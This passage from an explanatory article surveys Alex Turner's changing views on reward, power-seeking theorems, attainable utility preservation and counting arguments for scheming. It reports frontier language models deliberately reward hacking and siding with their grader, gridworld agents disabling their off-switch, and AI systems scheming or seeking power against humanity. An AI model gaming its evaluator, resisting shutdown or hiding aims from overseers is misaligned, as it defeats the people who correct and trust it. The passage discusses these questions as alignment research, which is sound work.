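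The third condition makes the first question stricter than the 2022 definition. A model that always preferred its grader's approval to finishing the task would be a reward optimizer under that definition, but if it neither tampered with nor deceived the grader, it would not falsify Turner's forecast.

### Systems that plan

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, looks like a counterexample. It searches possible continuations of a game, using a neural network to estimate how good each position is, and tends to choose moves with high estimated value. One LessWrong member, replying to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argued that a program that selects actions this way is plainly optimizing for reward.

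In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner was willing to call a planning system "reward-driven" if it was effective and most of its optimization came from direct search. Turner did not count AlphaZero, because it still played extremely well with search switched off. Its network might have learned to value something that was merely correlated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces.

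The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that the network's estimates come from reward and that enough search would correct any errors in them. Programs of this kind will sacrifice pieces to make a win more certain, because only the win earns a reward. These sacrifices show that the programs don't value pieces for their own sake, but they can't show that the programs value reward over winning, because the two always coincide in these games.

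Another reply to *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a more damaging objection, because it applies to the model-free methods to which Turner had limited the claim. In its example, only the left of two levers gives a reward, and REINFORCE trains a simple network, with no input, to pull that lever. If the levers then swap, the network keeps pulling the left one, as Turner's account would predict.

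Now suppose we train a network with a memory on the same task, through many swaps, and show it the rewards it has received. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then abruptly changes to the right one, without any change to its parameters. The network has learned to keep track of where the reward is and go after it. REINFORCE contains no plan for obtaining reward, yet it has produced a policy that adapts to obtain reward. The reply compares this to evolution, which produced people who can plan even though it cannot plan itself.

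The lever example has no task separate from the reward, so it can't show whether such a network would take the reward and skip the pizza. It does show that we can't infer from the update rule alone whether a trained policy cares about reward. The rule shows that a policy need not care, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular policy does.

Turner had gone further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that nobody had ever used RL to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review that called the essay deeply confused, replied that researchers certainly design RL algorithms with reward maximization in mind. If an AI would be unsafe when its learning worked as intended, she saw little reason to hope that imperfect learning would make it safe while leaving it highly capable. She compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach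 the moon because of errors in one's equations. This is a good reply to anyone who finds Turner's argument reassuring, but Turner had said explicitly that the essay was not a positive case for alignment being easy.

### Models and their graders

Later evidence from language models weighs against Turner's third claim. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems found reward hacks mostly by trial and error, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and deliberately take misaligned actions to score well. Turner's caution about inferring motives from written reasoning applies here too.

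Instructions don't reliably stop the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Joseph Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes results for one task under several prompts. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack. The model therefore probably didn't just misunderstand what the designer wanted. But a strong habit of cheating would produce the same rates as a desire for reward, and Rogero's definition of reward hacking leaves the motive open because it is based on the strategy and its score.

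*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes much closer to the test that Turner said was missing. A model that pursues whatever its grader rewards behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task, as long as the grader rewards that task. To tell them apart, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader's supposed preferences then conflicted with those of users or developers, and the researchers measured how often the models followed each.

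They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more as RL went on. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had been deliberately trained to reward hack. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

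This is hard to explain by habits alone. If training had only strengthened particular ways of writing code, a new belief about the grader should have had little effect on the models' behavior. The rising trend in o3 also suggests that RL caused at least part of the effect, though o3 had learned about reward from its pretraining, as we would expect from Turner's revised account.

The result does not settle Turner's first forecast, because a model can side with a grader without tampering with its verdicts or deceiving it. It is stronger evidence against the broader claim that systems trained with RL won't primarily optimize reward. Turner defended that claim in December 2025 mainly by pointing to how rarely a model had tampered, but these o3 versions could pursue the grader's approval without tampering.

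## Why Turner came to regret the power-seeking work

In the May 2023 warning on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner criticized the post's "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions". Turner concluded that if training doesn't usually produce agents that pursue reward, theorems about agents that pursue it perfectly lose most of their value as forecasts.

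The theorems count how many reward functions make a power-seeking action optimal in a fixed environment. Using that count to predict what trained systems will do requires assuming that they act optimally, or nearly so, for the reward function used in training. Turner still accepted the count but now rejected the assumption. In the candy example, two-thirds of reward functions make it optimal for a farsighted agent to wait. But if one network were trained on each of those functions, a network that tried candy early would become more likely to take it again, and might settle on candy before it had waited often enough to discover the chocolate. The share of trained networks that wait could then be well below two-thirds, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it.

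The alignment researcher Richard Ngo had made much the same objection in a LessWrong discussion while Turner still believed in the approach. Turner defended the theorems as a spherical cow, a simplified model that can be made more realistic later. Ngo replied that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon. The optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, and he thought it was more like a cheat sheet than like skill. Turner later added to the discussion that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error.

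One of Turner's arguments in that discussion did not depend on the agent acting optimally. People can see that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, so a superintelligent agent could see it too, even if it never found the best possible plan. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about optimality, but it fails if the agent isn't trying to score well on its reward function. Ngo had also raised that problem, noting that the goals a network might learn are very different from the reward functions people might write. Treating reward as a goal is therefore the more serious flaw, and the one Turner stresses in later warnings.

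### "Thousands of hours"

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, posted in March 2024, Turner admitted having "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that RL produces reward maximizers. In a footnote, Turner described themselves as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them.

A counting argument is an inference that training will probably produce a certain kind of system because most of the systems that would do well in training are of that kind. Turner mainly criticized an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue hidden aims later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so.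 There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to find one.

The essay's reply uses an analogy with overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answers to the rest, so nearly all such functions are useless at addition. Counting them would lead us to expect a network that had only memorized its examples. But the trained network could also solve problems that were not in its training data, so training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data.

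This objection works better against Carlsmith's argument than against Turner's own theorems, which count reward functions, which people choose, rather than networks. In both cases, though, the share of a set that has some property is the probability of getting that property only if every member of the set is equally likely to be picked. Turner has kept to this view in more recent comments, writing that counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the neural network prior, meaning the kinds of network that training tends to find.

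The 2024 essay left out systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. In the comments, a reader asked about training a powerful model for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency", but didn't think it would obviously end in disaster. This exception matters more now that developers train their models with much more RL.

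By October 2024, Turner felt conflicted about the two papers. Turner was happy and proud to have proved 281 theorems for the doctoral thesis, but thought the papers had treated reward as the agent's goal without saying so. Turner sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* so it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies help predict what RL will produce. Turner had found no mistake in the proofs, and had added disclaimers to the paper.

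In a discussion of Turner's 2022 essay on the doctorate, Turner asked readers to imagine someone saying in hindsight that alignment might never have been solved without the work on power-seeking, but found this implausible. A commenter disagreed, and added that the paper had helped convince machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. The commenter had often recommended it to people at DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay. Turner, however, was worried by the paper's power to persuade, since its theorems may reveal little about trained systems.

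### Impact and attainable utility

The power-seeking post is a chapter of *Reframing Impact*, so people reading the sequence in order now reach the 2023 warning halfway through. Turner also added a similar note to an earlier post about attainable utility preservation, calling the idea that reward functions specify goals a misconception. Readers wrote the reviews of the sequence's opening post and its main experimental post, while Turner later judged that work in added notes and essays.

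The sequence starts from the idea that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. A bomb in a city matters because it ruins people's lives, while the same explosion in an empty desert would move as much earth but matter to almost nobody. Turner used the term "attainable utility" for an agent's ability to achieve a particular goal. Some events change it only for agents with unusual goals, but others, such as the destruction of the planet, change it for nearly everyone.

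From here Turner arrived at the "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which holds that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because those policies seek power. If that is right, designers might prevent catastrophe by penalizing an agent for becoming more powerful, without having to specify human values. AUP was Turner's attempt to do this. It replaces the agent's ordinary reward R with

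R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/c) × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

Q(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal after taking action a in state s, and Q(s, ∅) measures the same after doing nothing. λ sets the severity of the penalty, and c puts it on a suitable scale. If there are several auxiliary goals, the designer averages their penalties.

In one of Turner's small test grid worlds, a crate stands between the agent and its destination. The shortest route permanently wedges the crate into a corner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent could score 10 on the auxiliary goal after doing nothing, 6 after wedging the crate, and 9 after pushing it aside. If λ/c is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for wedging the crate and 0.1 for pushing it aside, so the agent takes the longer route unless the shortcut earns at least 0.3 more reward.

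Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner tested this with a level in which the agent would be switched off after two turns unless it disabled its off-switch. An agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on made it more capable. At first, an agent penalized for both also disabled it, because it was comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one turn and then doing whatever best served the auxiliary goal, which usually included disabling the switch too. Turner fixed this by having the agent compare waiting for all five turns with disabling the switch and then waiting for four.

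The agent's behavior also depends on what it compares its impact with. In another level, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If it measures its impact against a world in which it had never acted, a saved vase counts as impact, because the vase would have broken in that world. So the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then pushes the vase back onto the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

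With these choices, AUP passed all five levels, as Turner reported in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a 2020 post in the sequence. Five random auxiliary goals were enough, though they contained no information about crates, vases or people. If the method simply preserved access to as many states as possible, it would need far more auxiliary goals in a larger world. So Turner and two collaborators tried it in SafeLife, a game with perhaps millions of states per level, in which the agent earns rewards for making or removing certain patterns but should leave existing green patterns alone.

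They first trained a separate network to compress each view of the game into 16 numbers, using views the agent had collected by acting at random. They then drew one random set of weights for those 16 numbers and used the weighted sum as the only auxiliary reward. The agent, trained with PPO, flawlessly completed most of the randomly generated levels, although nobody had told it that green patterns mattered. Turner knew of no theory that explained this. Turner thought the likely reason was that a big change to the level tends to alter the agent's prospects for many goals at once, usually including a randomly chosen one.

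Turner was then "pretty optimistic" that AUP would basically solve the problem of side effects for AI systems less capable than people. On 15 June 2021, Turner narrowed this claim to a significant part of the problem, for one agent working for one principal. Turner now expected AUP to have trouble when an agent doesn't physically interact with the things around it. A robot that knocks something over changes what it can do next, but an agent's effects on the other side of the world may hardly change what it can do, which leaves AUP little to penalize.

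The May 2023 warning affects the case for using AUP on very capable systems, because that case depends on a conjecture about optimal policies. It doesn't affect the SafeLife experiments, which measured what trained networks did. At the end of the sequence, Turner gave the conjecture a probability of 70%, and put 75% on the claim that agents trained by powerful RL algorithms on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world. Turner knew in 2020, and acknowledged in a footnote, that the theorems covered only optimal policies in fully observable environments, but relied on intuition to extend them further.

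By 2024, Turner also found the original worries quaint. Turner found it hard to imagine that a robot powered by a language model or something similar would understand a request to clean the room and still smash the vases to finish sooner, though it might break them through clumsiness. Turner thought AUP could still help make AI agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but that just asking the agents to check might be enough.

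### Agents that can be retargeted

In the May 2023 note, Turner recommends one paper from the power-seeking research as more realistic. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of an optimal agent with the weaker assumption that changing one of a decision procedure's inputs can redirect its choices.

In their Pac-Man example, moving left leads to death by ghost, and moving right can lead to a cherry or an apple. If the agent picks the outcome with the highest utility, the count is the same as in the candy example. Across all the ways to assign any three different utilities to the outcomes, staying alive is best twice as often as dying.

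The general theorem concerns any two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that whenever a setting of the input makes the procedure favour A, n rearrangements of that setting make it favour B. These rearrangements must be permissible inputs and must all be different. Then, among all the permissible rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because the utility of death can be swapped with that of either fruit.

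The proof doesn't require the agent to be optimal. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also satisfies the condition, as does one that samples a few plans and takes the best. The input doesn't have to be a utility function and could be a whole number from 1 to 6, with the agent choosing death only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that chooses death whatever the input, since changing the input can't redirect it.

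To apply this to machine learning, Turner and Tadepalli treated the entire training process as the procedure, with a reward function as input and a trained policy as output. They discussed *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. An older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so the designer can't redirect it to other rooms by changing the values of the items. An algorithm that explores better might also stay in the first room, but because the key there is worth more than a sword a few rooms away. If the designer swaps the two values, training will produce a policy that leaves to fetch the sword.

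Turner and Tadepalli concluded that better algorithms tend to be easier to retarget, which is much of why they are useful, and that sufficiently advanced algorithms will therefore tend to train power-seeking agents. On this account, DQN is harmless because it isn't advanced enough.

This paper fits Turner's later view of reward better than the 2021 paper does. The trained agent doesn't have to want reward or know what it is. It's enough that a different reward would have made the agent bring about a different outcome, which researchers can test. Turner thought this paper, unlike its predecessor, "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents and training processes.

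Two weaknesses remain. First, like the 2021 version, the theorem counts rearrangements that designers don't choose among evenly. In a separate note on the theorems, Turner called it unrealistic to assume that people might specify every possible shuffling of utilities among outcomes, because in practice they reward visible features such as eating dots or scoring touchdowns. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows for this by counting only permissible inputs, but someone then has to show that enough of the rearranged inputs are permissible. Second, the extension to advanced agents assumes that such agents will pursue internal goals and that different rewards will produce different goals, and Turner and Tadepalli label both assumptions speculation.

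Turner has not been consistent about the paper. In the 2023 note, Turner presented it as an improvement, but in the March 2024 footnote, Turner called both it and its predecessor irrelevant. Even when announcing it, Turner was more excited about other work and feared that sharing the result would only worsen confusion about utility maximization. These judgements are easier to reconcile if the theorem is a conditional statement about retargetable agents and Turner's complaint is about using it to predict what training will produce.

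### Goals that a trained agent might have

An agent that doesn't care about reward can still care about something else. If training leaves it wanting diamonds, it has the usual reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, whatever reward produced the desire. Turner accepts this. When conceding Ngo's point, Turner added that the theorems do have interesting implications for an agent's internal utility function, as opposed to the reward function used to train it. That leaves the question of which goals training produces.

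Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close this gap by extending the theorems to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent facing a new choice about whether to shut down is likely to avoid shutting down. The training rewards don't cover that situation, so the best action there can differ between the goals consistent with them, and for most of those goals it is to stay on.

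This avoids the mistake of treating reward as the goal. But it brings back the problem with the addition example, because many goals fit the training data, just as many functions fit the 992 sums. Training may strongly prefer some of those goals, which may or may not be the ones that favour staying on. Ngo had suggested, as a hypothetical, that networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. In that case, most rewards would produce agents that did well without any instrumental goals. The result is still useful for predicting what to expect if training has no such preference.

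The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the theorems on other grounds, which would matter even if trained agents did maximize reward. In *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he examined several theorems, including those in both of Turner's papers and in Krakovna and Kramar's, and asked how far they support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival. His 2026 paper extends the criticism to a leading informal argument for instrumental convergence. Avoiding a ghost or leaving the first room of a temple is very different from taking control from humanity, and a theorem about having more options doesn't establish how many an agent will try to acquire, or at whose expense.

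Turner returned to the subject in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, written in late 2025 or later. The essay responds to Zack Davis and Rob Bensinger's claim that the danger lies in the set of possible plans, not in the AI's mind. Bensinger had argued that a random plan from all those that would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal, such as emulating a whole human brain, would very probably kill everyone if carried out.

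Turner pointed out that this differs from instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals favour similar actions. Bensinger was claiming that most successful plans for one hard goal are dangerous. Turner thought both theses depend on how an AI chooses its plans. The world determines how much an AI lowers its chance of success by insisting on a safe plan, but whether the AI accepts that loss depends on how it makes decisions. He supported this with the theorems from the 2022 paper, which state conditions on decision-making under which convergence follows.

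A commenter thought this proved too little. Imagine two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. If you close the door, you will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, you could track every particle and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but the explanation is still a good one. Perhaps the dangers of AI are similar, and the number of lethal plans explains most of what could go wrong. The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown otherwise.

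Turner disagreed somewhat, repeating that the fault can't lie in the set of plans alone, because something has to select from it. The addition example gives this some support, since training selected a rare kind of function from an overwhelming majority of bad ones. However, those researchers could check the network's sums against the right answers, and nobody can yet do the same for the plans of a system more capable than its designers.
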